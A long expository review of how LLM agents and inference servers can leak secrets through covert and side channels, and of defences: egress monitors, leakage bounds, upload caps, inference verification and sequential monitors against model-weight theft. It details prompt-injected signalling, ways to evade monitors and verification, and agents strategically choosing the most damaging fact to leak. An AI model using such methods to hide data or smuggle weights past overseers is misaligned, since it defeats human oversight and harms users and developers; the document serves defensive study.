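An assistant can leak a secret even if it writes only to approved people and never quotes anything confidential. Suppose a hostile email from an approved correspondent contains an instruction to sign the reply "Kind regards" if the user's mailbox mentions a lawsuit, and "Best wishes" otherwise. The reply would go to an allowlisted address and pass a content filter, but the attacker would learn whether the mailbox mentions a lawsuit.

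The sign-off is a covert channel, which someone uses on purpose. A side channel leaks information by accident, for example through the time a computer takes to respond, even though every part of the system works as intended. When a defender blocks a covert channel, its user may switch to another. With a side channel, only the people listening to it might adapt.

### Signals in ordinary actions

An agent can hide data in text by choosing between synonyms, adding spaces or invisible characters, or reordering a list. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) also lists ways of hiding data in pictures and sound, such as colour changes too small to see, the order in which an agent sends a batch of images, and tones too high or too quiet to hear. An agent can send four images in 24 orders, which is enough to carry 4.6 bits. The number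 of messages, the pauses between them and errors can also carry data. In CaMeL's retry loop, for example, each blocked plan can leak a bit.

Some of these signals are much more reliable than others. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in web research agents. In each trial, a page on the attacker's site offered four references, only one of which matched what the agent was looking for. Each version of the page encoded the agent's choice in a different kind of signal. The researchers then tried to infer the choice, which carries two bits of information, from the requests that reached the site.

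| Signal | Trials that produced a signal | Correct guesses in those trials | Approximate bits carried, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which page the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.6 |
| Whether it requests a page at all | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.4 |
| Number of requests | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.7 |
| Order of requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| Amount of data fetched | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.4 |
| Delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.4 |

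The last column is roughly calculated from the share of correct guesses, assuming wrong guesses fall evenly on the other three references. Offering more links doesn't necessarily get more information out. With 16 links, the theoretical capacity doubled to four bits, but accuracy fell to 50%, so the links carried about one bit, less than with four links.

Liang and colleagues then built an attack from a series of such questions, moving from broad subjects to narrow ones. The agent opens the links that suit its task, so its path reveals the task without the attack ever telling it to reveal anything. In a test on 500 questions from StackExchange, the attack needed about 6.5 rounds per question and recovered the main concepts with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. That score excludes the 6% of attempts that produced no usable path. The attacker also has to get a link onto a page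 that the agent reads, and the researchers put theirs on pages that agents had visited in earlier runs.

Four existing defences, including Fides, lowered the score by at most 0.03. This isn't surprising for Fides, because explicit secrecy deliberately leaves out the reasons for an agent's actions. Liang and colleagues lowered the score much further, to 0.39, by making the requests independent of the private task. Their agent fetches a set amount of material regardless of what the user wants, then selects from the local copies, where the site's owner can't see what it chooses.

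### Secrets that shape a story

A secret can also influence a model's writing when nobody has asked the model to leak it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained its word, but one model whose secret was "violin" wrote about an elegant stringed instrument. When a model was shown two stories and asked which was written with a given secret word, it chose correctly 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models that wrote stories, compared with 50% for guessing.

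Stronger instructions backfired. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to avoid every theme connected with its word, the guesser's accuracy fell from 42% to 9%, but anyone who reversed the guesses would be right 91% of the time. The information revealed by each guess therefore rose from about 0.02 bits to about 0.57. The instruction did make the exact word harder to name. Across all seven models, correct names fell from 45 in 210 attempts to 2.

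Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models produced the same few jokes whatever the secret was. This is consistent with the case for typed handoffs, since a format with few possible outputs can carry little information about a secret.

A model's refusal to reveal something is weak evidence that it is keeping the secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but the researchers used decoders to extract information about the number from the models' outputs.

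### Whisper Leak

Side channels can also expose a conversation to someone who has no contact with the model. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words but barely changes the length of each piece, so an eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each one. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether this sequence reveals what the user asked about.

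The two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a model's help and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the topic from the encrypted traffic, and held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. They scored each classifier by its area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it ranks every conversation on the topic above every other. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 98% for these 17, but its detailed results show only 13 at that level.)

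A real eavesdropper would be looking for a rare topic in heavy traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected results for 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimate that the eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

Supporting that estimate would take a lot of data. Suppose the classifier wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 50,000. Among 10,000 unrelated conversations and one real target, the eavesdropper would expect 0.2 false alarms and 0.2 correct ones, so half the alarms would be wrong. The researchers had fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, too few to rule out an error that rare. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the amount and variety of the test data limit the projections. It names internet providers, governments and people on the same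 Wi-Fi network as possible eavesdroppers.

Each of the three defences that McDonald and Bar Or tested helped only partly. On versions of GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect:

- adding random text to each piece lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%;
- sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%;
- inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubles or triples the traffic.

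OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed protections between August and October 2025. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on its own service. That judgement is plausible, even though the attack still scored 92.9% there. In the 10,000-to-one projection, if an eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations on a service where the attack scored 93.4%, about 98 of every 100 conversations flagged would be false alarms. More training data could reduce the false alarms, since the researchers' classifiers were still improving as they collected more.

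Traffic analysis can still reveal what encrypted chats are about. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted encrypted chats into six kinds of request with 76.7% accuracy, and identified which of ten tasks a team of agents was working on up to 90.7% of the time. They ran small open models on their own server, and the eavesdropper knew all the possible answers in advance, so the figures don't show how well commercial providers' protections work.

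### Leakage over repeated use

A small leak matters more if an attacker can use it many times. Let *S* be the secret, and let *Y*₁ to *Y*ₜ be what an observer sees over *T* uses of a channel with a capacity of *C* bits. Mutual information, written *I*(*S*; *Y*), is the number of bits that *Y* reveals about *S*. The total is what the first observation reveals, plus whatever each later one adds to those before it. No observation can add more than *C*, so

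*I*(*S*; *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₜ) ≤ *T* · *C*.

At one bit per run, an agent needs at least 256 runs to leak a full 256-bit encryption key, but only one to leak a yes-or-no medical fact.

The attacker may not need the whole key. After 200 runs, only 56 bits are unknown, and purpose-built hardware could search 2^56 possibilities by 1998. A safe leakage budget must therefore be well below the key's length. It must also cover all sessions and all copies of the agent with access to the same key, because an attacker can combine what they leak.

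*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) shows how hard it can be to choose one budget for everything. Its system lets a cloud service see answers based on a user's private documents and uses a ledger to count each answer against a budget. A cap of 16 nats, or about 23 bits, preserved most of the system's usefulness. But a six-digit login code holds only about 20 bits, and the researchers concede that the cap is too loose to protect a short secret.

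### The query bound

Most real signals are noisy, so the attacker has to repeat a query to be confident of the answer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for the number of queries needed:

*N* = log₂(1/ε) / *I*,

where *I* is the number of bits that each response reveals about what the attacker wants to know, and ε is the error rate the attacker will accept. If each response reveals 0.01 bits, getting the error rate down to 1% takes about 664 queries. Halving the leak doubles the number of queries. Demanding far more certainty, with an error rate of 0.01%, also only doubles it.

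The formula was tested on seven models with three kinds of attack: extracting a developer's hidden instructions, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. Attackers needed about 1,000 queries when they saw only the answers, about 100 when they also saw the model's numerical scores for each possible next token, and a few dozen when they saw its reasoning. A developer can therefore make a limit on queries much more effective by hiding the scores and the reasoning.

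For attacks that learned from earlier responses, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the leak. On a logarithmic plot, the slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the predicted −1. Attacks that only reworded a fixed request received the same extra information but did not use it, and their slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a minimum, but it is safer to treat it as a rule of thumb for faint signals. If a channel gives a clean yes-or-no answer, one query settles the matter, while the formula requires nearly seven for an error rate of 1%. For a yes-or-no fact with even odds, a sound minimum is

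*N* ≥ (1 − *h*(ε)) / *I*,

where *h*(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the uncertainty that an error rate of ε leaves. With a leak of 0.01 bits per query and a 1% error rate, this gives 92 queries instead of 664. A developer who relied on the original formula might think that a limit of 500 queries was safe when nothing guarantees it.

For a secret with *K* equally likely values, the paper also derives *N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*, which avoids this problem. For a 256-bit key, with *I* at one bit per query and ε at 1%, this gives at least 253 queries, close to the 256 from the capacity argument.

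### A monitor that rewrites what leaves

Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, is designed to shrink the covert channels themselves. It sits where an agent's messages leave the system and assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send. It rewrites messages so that hidden data doesn't survive, rather than relying on detection, because some hiding methods are provably undetectable.

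For text, the monitor removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and standardizes spacing and data fields. It can also replace each synonym or contraction with one standard choice, or have a language model rephrase the whole message. The monitor can release messages at a fixed pace to stop an agent from signalling through pauses.

For images, the monitor reduces the number of levels in each colour channel from 256 to 64, which destroys anything hidden in the two lowest bits of each value. For sound, it removes very quiet tones and frequencies outside the range of human hearing. But an attacker can also encode data as audible notes, and Metere argues that no classifier can reliably tell these from real audio. The monitor therefore relies on digital signatures. When the system starts, its operator lists the trusted signing keys and the permitted kinds of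 media. The monitor passes properly signed files through unchanged and scrambles everything else. An attacker who hijacks a trusted image generator could still get it to sign hidden data until it restarts.

The monitor also keeps a capacity ledger for each destination. It estimates how many hidden bits a suspicious message could hold and deducts them from an allowance that refills over time. Once the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Because the allowance refills, the ledger limits the rate of leakage but not the total. With 16 bits to start with and one more each hour, a 256-bit key would take at least ten days to leak, so the operator could replace the key every week, before all of it had leaked. This works only if the ledger counts all the hidden data. The scanner that makes the estimates looks mainly for random-looking text and may miss a secret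 spread across ordinary sentences.

To measure what remains, Metere wrote fifteen encoders, each with a matching decoder. Each encoder hides random bits in a message, image or sound. The monitor processes it, and the decoder then tries to recover the bits. The score is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the decoder's output. With every protection on, fourteen of the fifteen scored zero.

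The exception was the brightness of images, since making every image equally bright would ruin them. The monitor rounds brightness to eight levels, so it can carry at most three bits per image. Without the ledger, 86 images could carry a 256-bit key.

The default settings are much weaker because they avoid changes that might damage legitimate messages. They cut the capacity of the text channels by an average of 60.2%. Data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded characters got through intact, although the monitor flagged it every time. Both the monitor and the benchmark come from Metere's company, Enclawed.

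### Why zero doesn't mean closed

A score of zero shows that a particular encoder no longer works. A channel's capacity is the most that any encoder and decoder could get through it. Testing fifteen encoders therefore shows only that the capacity is at least what the best of them achieved, and a sixteenth might get more through.

Metere acknowledges that an attacker can recover all the hidden data despite the image protection by moving it to the third-lowest bit. Each colour value still has 64 possible levels, or six bits, so an image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size in Metere's tests, could carry up to about 295,000 bits. Most of those combinations would look like noise, so the practical figure is lower, but testing fifteen encoders can't establish how much lower.

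Text has the same problem, because standardising the synonyms doesn't change which fact comes first or what the message is about. The stories in Holtzman and West's experiment leaked information through their themes, which a faithful paraphrase would keep. Rephrasing by a language model might remove more, but Metere left it out of the benchmark because its results vary from run to run.

Setting a firm upper limit on a hidden channel's capacity requires counting every difference the receiver could detect, which is practical only when the format is narrow. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, uses fixed templates for sensitive output, pads it to standard sizes and sends requests in set time windows, but its designers still don't expect to eliminate covert channels. Metere also accepts that one bit can always leak through the agent's choice of whether to send anything.

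### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

Even a sound limit on how many bits a hidden channel can carry doesn't limit the harm those bits can do. In Lampson's original problem, a dishonest service hides customer data in its bill. Schroeder de Witt asks what changes when the service and its owner can reason strategically.

A faulty conventional program doesn't single out a customer's credit score over some random fragment of the record, but a capable agent can work out which fact would do the most damage and use the whole channel to leak it. The receiver has to know what the signal means, but the agent and receiver may not need to agree on a code. If both know enough about the world to recognize the same obvious question, such as whether a job applicant has a serious illness, the channel only has to carry the answer.

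According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender does not choose strategically what to leak.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the receiver's uncertainty about it in bits.

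Prompt injection makes it easier for an attacker to defeat the limit. The email about the lawsuit specifies both the damaging fact and the code, so the assistant doesn't have to devise one and the two sides don't need any shared background. An inbound limit that keeps such instructions away from the model writing the reply would remove this advantage.

Protecting short facts requires a very low limit on channel capacity. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has one bit of entropy, and whether a patient has a condition that affects one person in a hundred has only 0.08 bits. One error-free bit can reveal either fact, so narrowing the channel isn't enough. The designer has to keep the fact from influencing the message at all, for example by having a model that has never seen the medical file write the reply.

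Schroeder de Witt's note makes an argument without new experiments, though it cites studies in which language models settled on common conventions without prior agreement. It acknowledges that researchers have long measured leaks by their value to an attacker as well as by their size. Its distinctive point is that the sender may choose what to leak with that value in mind. The note predicts that more capable AI will help the leaking agents more than their overseers, because better monitoring mostly reduces the number of bits leaked. This prediction seems less certain, since a capable overseer could also identify the most damaging facts in advance and withhold them from the agents.

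Ordinary capacity limits are still useful for diffuse secrets, where the harm is spread over many bits, as Schroeder de Witt says. Nobody can reconstruct years of correspondence from a 100-bit leak, however cleverly an agent chooses the bits. But the same mailbox may hold a login code that takes 20 bits to leak and a diagnosis that takes less than one, so a limit that protects the correspondence may not protect either of them. Capacity limits work best for secrets that are very large and of little use in fragments, such as the weights of a large model, which a thief might try to smuggle out inside ordinary responses.

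## Capping outbound data to protect model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, while a page of text takes about 3,000 bytes, so a thief has to move the equivalent of over 300 million pages. Limiting the volume of outgoing data is therefore a good way to protect the weights.

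In the usual scenario, the attacker has already taken over an inference server, a computer that runs the model and sends its answers to customers. The defence doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

### A limit on uploads

Ryan Greenblatt proposed this defence in 2024 in "Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits". As Rinberg (2026) explains in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, if the only cable out of a machine can carry at most 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker with full control of the machine can't take more than that. A simple device at the exit can count bytes without interpreting them, which leaves much less to attack than a filter that has to judge content.

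If outbound data is capped at 100 gigabytes a day, stealing a terabyte of model weights takes at least ten days. An attacker working that fast would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would soon notice. An attacker who used only 1% of the cap would need 1,000 days. The cap therefore gives the developer time to detect the theft and respond, but it fails if the whole model can be copied out before anyone reacts.

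Greenblatt expected such a limit to be practical because the number of tokens a top model ever produces might be roughly comparable to its number of weights. Greenblatt based this estimate on the ratio of training data to model size then considered efficient, and on the view that a company that spends far more on running its best model than on training it would usually do better to train a better one. The estimate is less true of small, heavily used models designed to be cheap to run.

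Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict how fast data can leave the environments that hold the model weights, and security systems can block the traffic if unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company aims to lower the limits until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic said that setting limits had the side benefit of forcing it to work out what data was leaving its systems.

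Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) still lists these controls and describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". It claims only that the controls make large thefts slower and easier to detect. Anthropic's protections at this level don't cover state attackers with novel techniques, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

### Compressed weights leave faster

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times before sending them, with little loss, because they can spend computing time restoring the model afterwards. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights would take 15 hours to send at 16 times compression and 2.4 hours at 100 times.

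The evidence for these ratios is uneven. This table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
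| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The claimed 16-fold reduction is based on the smaller model at 1.15 bits, where the reduction is closer to 14-fold. That model's MMLU score barely fell, but it became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its perplexity (roughly the number of likely options for each next word) rising by about half. The larger model's performance fell far more, though the researchers also put much less work into restoring it.

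The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160 and still matched the originals closely, but they didn't run full tests of what the compressed model could do. They suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. If so, the models most worth stealing would also be the easiest to compress, but nobody has shown this for models that large.

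To estimate how much compression helps a thief, they use a simple formula for the number of days a theft takes:

*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*).

Here *M* is the size of the weights in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *s* is the share of their output that can carry hidden data. In the paper's example, the model has 1.8 trillion weights and the attacker controls 200,000 accounts. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, a tenth of which can carry stolen data. The theft would take 6,000 days without compression and about 188 days with 32 times compression. If the defender has a fixed 0.1% chance of catching the attacker each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from 0.2% to 83%.

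These inputs are rough guesses, and a real attacker would probably be easier to catch the more data they sent. The kind of output also matters. If each user also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take under four days by the same formula. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that the tightest limit applies to a server that sends only text.

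They also tried to make weights harder to compress, but this increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%.

### Customer traffic sets the minimum

A developer can't set the cap below the amount of data its customers need. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size, so a cap at the level of normal traffic would delay theft of the weights by only a day. On these numbers, Greenblatt seems too optimistic in hoping that a model's lifetime output would be comparable in size to its weights, although the traffic is spread over several models and many data centres.

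The traffic estimate also contains an arithmetic error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on another service, at two bytes each, and arrives at 500 gigabytes instead of two terabytes. After correcting this, the remaining steps give four terabytes a day for OpenAI, enough to carry the weights out in six hours. But Rinberg assumes that half of all tokens are output and acknowledges that the true share is probably lower. A commenter on the article put it at about a tenth, which would reduce the total to 0.8 terabytes. The same commenter estimated that a data centre's daily output and a model's weights are each 1 to 10 terabytes, and Rinberg largely agreed.

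Greenblatt proposed getting around this minimum by compressing the legitimate text before it leaves. The developer keeps a weak model, one whose theft would matter little, both inside and outside the protected area. The inner copy predicts each token of the answer, and the system sends only enough information to correct the prediction. A token to which the weak model assigns probability *P* takes about −log₂ *P* bits to send, so a token with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits, and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6. The outer copy makes the same predictions and rebuilds the text exactly.

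In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary small model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Adding small extensions trained on particular subjects reduced this to 9%, or to about 10% when the system had to choose the extension from the customer's question alone. At 9%, a terabyte of daily traffic fits under a cap of 90 gigabytes a day, and stealing a terabyte of weights would take 11 days instead of one.

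An attacker who compresses the weights can steal them faster than if neither side had compressed anything. Weights that are 16 times smaller fill 62.5 gigabytes, which would pass through the lowered cap in about 17 hours.

The developer can shrink outbound data further if it doesn't need to preserve the exact wording. When Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible and then compressed the result, the text shrank to between 3.4% and 3.9% of its original size. That would lengthen the theft to between 26 and 29 days. They tested this on mathematics and programming problems, where a short answer can easily be as good as a long one, but it might be less satisfactory for a customer who wanted an essay.

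Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the protected area drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it handled a certain step correctly. The large model inside runs an identical copy of the small one, so it already has the draft and the questions and sends only the ten replies. The small model then revises its draft. Ten bits are between 0.06% and 0.4% of a full answer. At 0.4%, the method would delay the theft by 250 days.

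Even with the ten replies, the small model often gets the answer wrong. Of the problems that only the larger models had solved, it could then solve 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones, though the 72% is based on only 12 problems. Much of the gain did not depend on the large model, because the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and did better on two of the eight benchmarks. Rinberg calls the scheme unready for production, and a provider would need to fall back on ordinary compression whenever the small model failed.

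### Recomputing a sample of answers

Even under a low cap, an attacker can smuggle out some data, because answers must still reach customers and their wording can encode stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a way to reduce how much can be hidden in those answers. The method relies on a language model's output being much more constrained than it looks.

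A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, the software should pick the same token every time, so an attacker who swaps in another token to encode data leaves a mismatch. Uncompromised servers also produce a few mismatches, because computers round their calculations slightly differently depending on how busy they are. This can change which token is picked when two are almost tied. In the researchers' tests, rounding could change the outcome for only about 2% of tokens.

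The check has six steps:

1. A trusted logging system records every prompt, answer and seed before the answer leaves.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the records, which the attacker must not be able to predict.
3. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the probabilities at every position, which takes much less computing than writing the answer again.
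4. It recreates the pseudorandom numbers from the seed and estimates how likely an honest server was to pick each token, allowing for rounding.
5. It classes a token as safe if it was likely enough. An unlikely token is suspicious if it was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers came in, and dangerous if it wasn't.
6. It adds up how much data the answer could have hidden.

The last step uses the same counting as a typed handoff. If *A*ₜ is the set of tokens that would pass as safe at position *t*, an attacker who sends only safe tokens can hide at most

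Σ log₂ |*A*ₜ|

bits in the whole answer. Where only one token would pass, the attacker can hide nothing. A suspicious token from the top eight can carry three bits, and a dangerous one can carry as much as the whole vocabulary allows. The limit holds whatever code the attacker uses.

The sample can be small, whether the server sends thousands of answers or billions. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, checking 460 answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A 99% chance of including at least 100 requires checking about 12,500 answers.

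### How much can still leak

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 200,000 = 17.6 bits, so an attacker who freely chooses every token needs about 450 billion tokens to send a terabyte. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models that Rinberg and colleagues tested, verification left less than 0.5% of that capacity. That is about 0.09 bits per token, so the attacker would need roughly 90 trillion tokens. If a provider's traffic could otherwise carry the weights out in one day, the theft would take more than 200 days with verification.

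By then the model may be out of date, and the developer will have had over half a year to find the intruder. But the 200-day figure assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. Compressing them by a factor of 16 cuts the time to 12.5 days, and a factor of 100 cuts it to two.

Rinberg and colleagues also derive stricter limits for cases where the person receiving the data doesn't know the seed. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, an attacker without time to search for convenient answers can hide about 0.02 bits per token. At that rate, the full-size theft would take more than two years. They warn that an attacker might find prompts with many more near-ties. They say their strongest limit is one that requires the server to fetch its random numbers one token at a time. But with the same 2%, its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, so the formula probably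 contains an error.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the leak. The paper's abstract gives a per-token rate below 1% (10⁻²), but the body gives 0.01% (10⁻²%). If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag at least one token in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would do so in more than 99%. A security team could not investigate every flagged token at either rate, and the paper leaves each provider to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm.

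The guarantee also holds only if the logs are complete, the attacker doesn't control the seeds, and the verification server is neither compromised nor itself a route for leaking data. Isolating that server can help, since it needs to send out little more than its verdicts. The method doesn't cover data hidden in timing, and it can't stop a competitor from training a model on ordinary answers.

### Watching for months without false alarms

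An attacker who changes only a few tokens per answer may never produce one that looks dangerous. A monitor therefore has to combine evidence from many answers, but if it keeps checking for long enough, it will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

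Their monitor measures how far ahead the leading token was at each mismatch. Rounding often changes which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, but rarely when one is well ahead, so a mismatch with a large lead is more suspicious. For each of seven lead thresholds, the monitor records whether an answer contains a mismatch with at least that lead. It compares this with *q*, a cautious estimate of how often such mismatches appear in answers from a period when the server was known to be honest.

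The evidence then works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The stake, λ, depends only on earlier answers. Suppose *q* is 0.1 and λ is 5. A mismatch multiplies the money by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the server is honest and mismatches occur in 10% of answers, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is exactly fair. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning 1 into 200. The monitor averages the money across the seven thresholds and raises the alarm at 200. The other half of the 1% covers the possibility that the estimates of *q* were too low.

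The researchers tested the monitor on streams of 250 answers, against one attacker who couldn't see the seed and one who could. The attacker who knows the seed can hide data only in near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The table gives the results for the fastest version of that attack:

| Model | Median answers before an alarm, attacker without the seed | Hidden bits per token, attacker with the seed | Streams caught, attacker with the seed |
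|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor caught every stream from the attacker without the seed and raised no false alarms. The streams reused the same 250 test answers in different combinations, so the proof supports the 1% figure better than this test does. The proof holds only if customers' prompts and the server's software stay much as they were during calibration, so a provider has to recalibrate after an update.

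If an attacker has the seed, the defense's success depends on how noisy the honest server is. The two models with poor results produce several times as many honest mismatches as the other two, including some where one token was well ahead of the others. An attacker can hide data among these mismatches. Keeping the seed away from the software that picks the tokens would help, but this is hard to guarantee once an attacker controls the server.

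The researchers also turned the 2025 classification into an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It went off in at least 98% of honest streams and missed every attack by the attacker without the seed. That attacker's swapped tokens were all among the model's top choices, so they were classified as suspicious rather than dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't proposed this alarm rule, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. The missed attacks carried 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.09 that verification is supposed to allow. A provider therefore also has to react to an excess of suspicious tokens, or the limit on leakage doesn't hold.

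At 0.03 bits per token, the undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B would need about 260 trillion tokens to move a terabyte. A provider sending 450 billion tokens a day would take more than a year and a half to send that many, even if the attacker used every answer.

### Secrets small enough to fit under any cap

The same leak is fast enough for almost anything smaller than a model. The table shows how long various secrets take to leave through a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, if the attacker can use all of it or only the 0.5% that verification might leave:

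| Secret | Size | Using the whole cap | Using 0.5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 10 days | 5.5 years |
| The same weights, compressed 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 15 hours | 125 days |
| A fine-tuned add-on | 100 megabytes | 86 seconds | 4.8 hours |
| A ten-page research plan | 30 kilobytes | 0.03 seconds | 5 seconds |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | 6 milliseconds |

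A fine-tuned add-on is a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to one company's work. The company may run a public model and keep only the add-on secret. It would also have less traffic, so it could set a lower cap, but the lower cap doesn't help much because the add-on is so small. Rinberg considers a team that sends out a gigabyte a day. At that rate, a 100-megabyte add-on could leave in 2.4 hours. With the best exact compression of the team's text, the theft would still take only about a day.

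A research idea can be worth as much as a model but fit on a page. A competitor may need only a few sentences to copy a developer's cheaper training method.

Continuous monitoring doesn't close this gap. At the undetected rate of 0.03 bits per token, an attacker can send a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of average length in that test. Even the attacks that the monitor caught might have succeeded, because by the median time of the alarm, the attacker without the seed could have sent a whole key from three of the four models (470 to 740 bits each) and roughly 130 bits from the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B.

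A stolen encryption key can also expose the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the model from a separate storage service, where the cap on the inference server doesn't apply. The attacker then needs to get only the key out of the developer's main systems. To prevent this, the developer can keep the key in hardware that never releases it and put the same limits on the backups as on the servers that run the model.

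## What the restrictions cost and how products apply them

A limit that stops an attacker usually also forces the system to refuse some legitimate tasks. It also adds computation, design work for each application, and requests for the user's approval.

Some refusals are unavoidable. If the user tells the email assistant to do everything on the to-do list that a colleague sent this morning, the right actions depend on untrusted text, so a strict design has to refuse or ask the user to vouch for the email. A more capable model can't solve this problem, because "send the sales figures to this address" could appear on a legitimate list or a malicious one.

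With refusals like these, strict designs lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Extra calls to a reader and longer plans also use more tokens, nearly twice as many for CaMeL-NOVA. The design work continues after launch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

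### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that earlier studies made strict designs look worse than they are by comparing a defended agent that could never ask for help with an undefended agent that could do anything. In practice, products without flow restrictions often make the user approve risky actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, lets its agent read freely in Visual Studio Code but asks for approval before other tool calls. Label tracking can show that some of these approvals are unnecessary.

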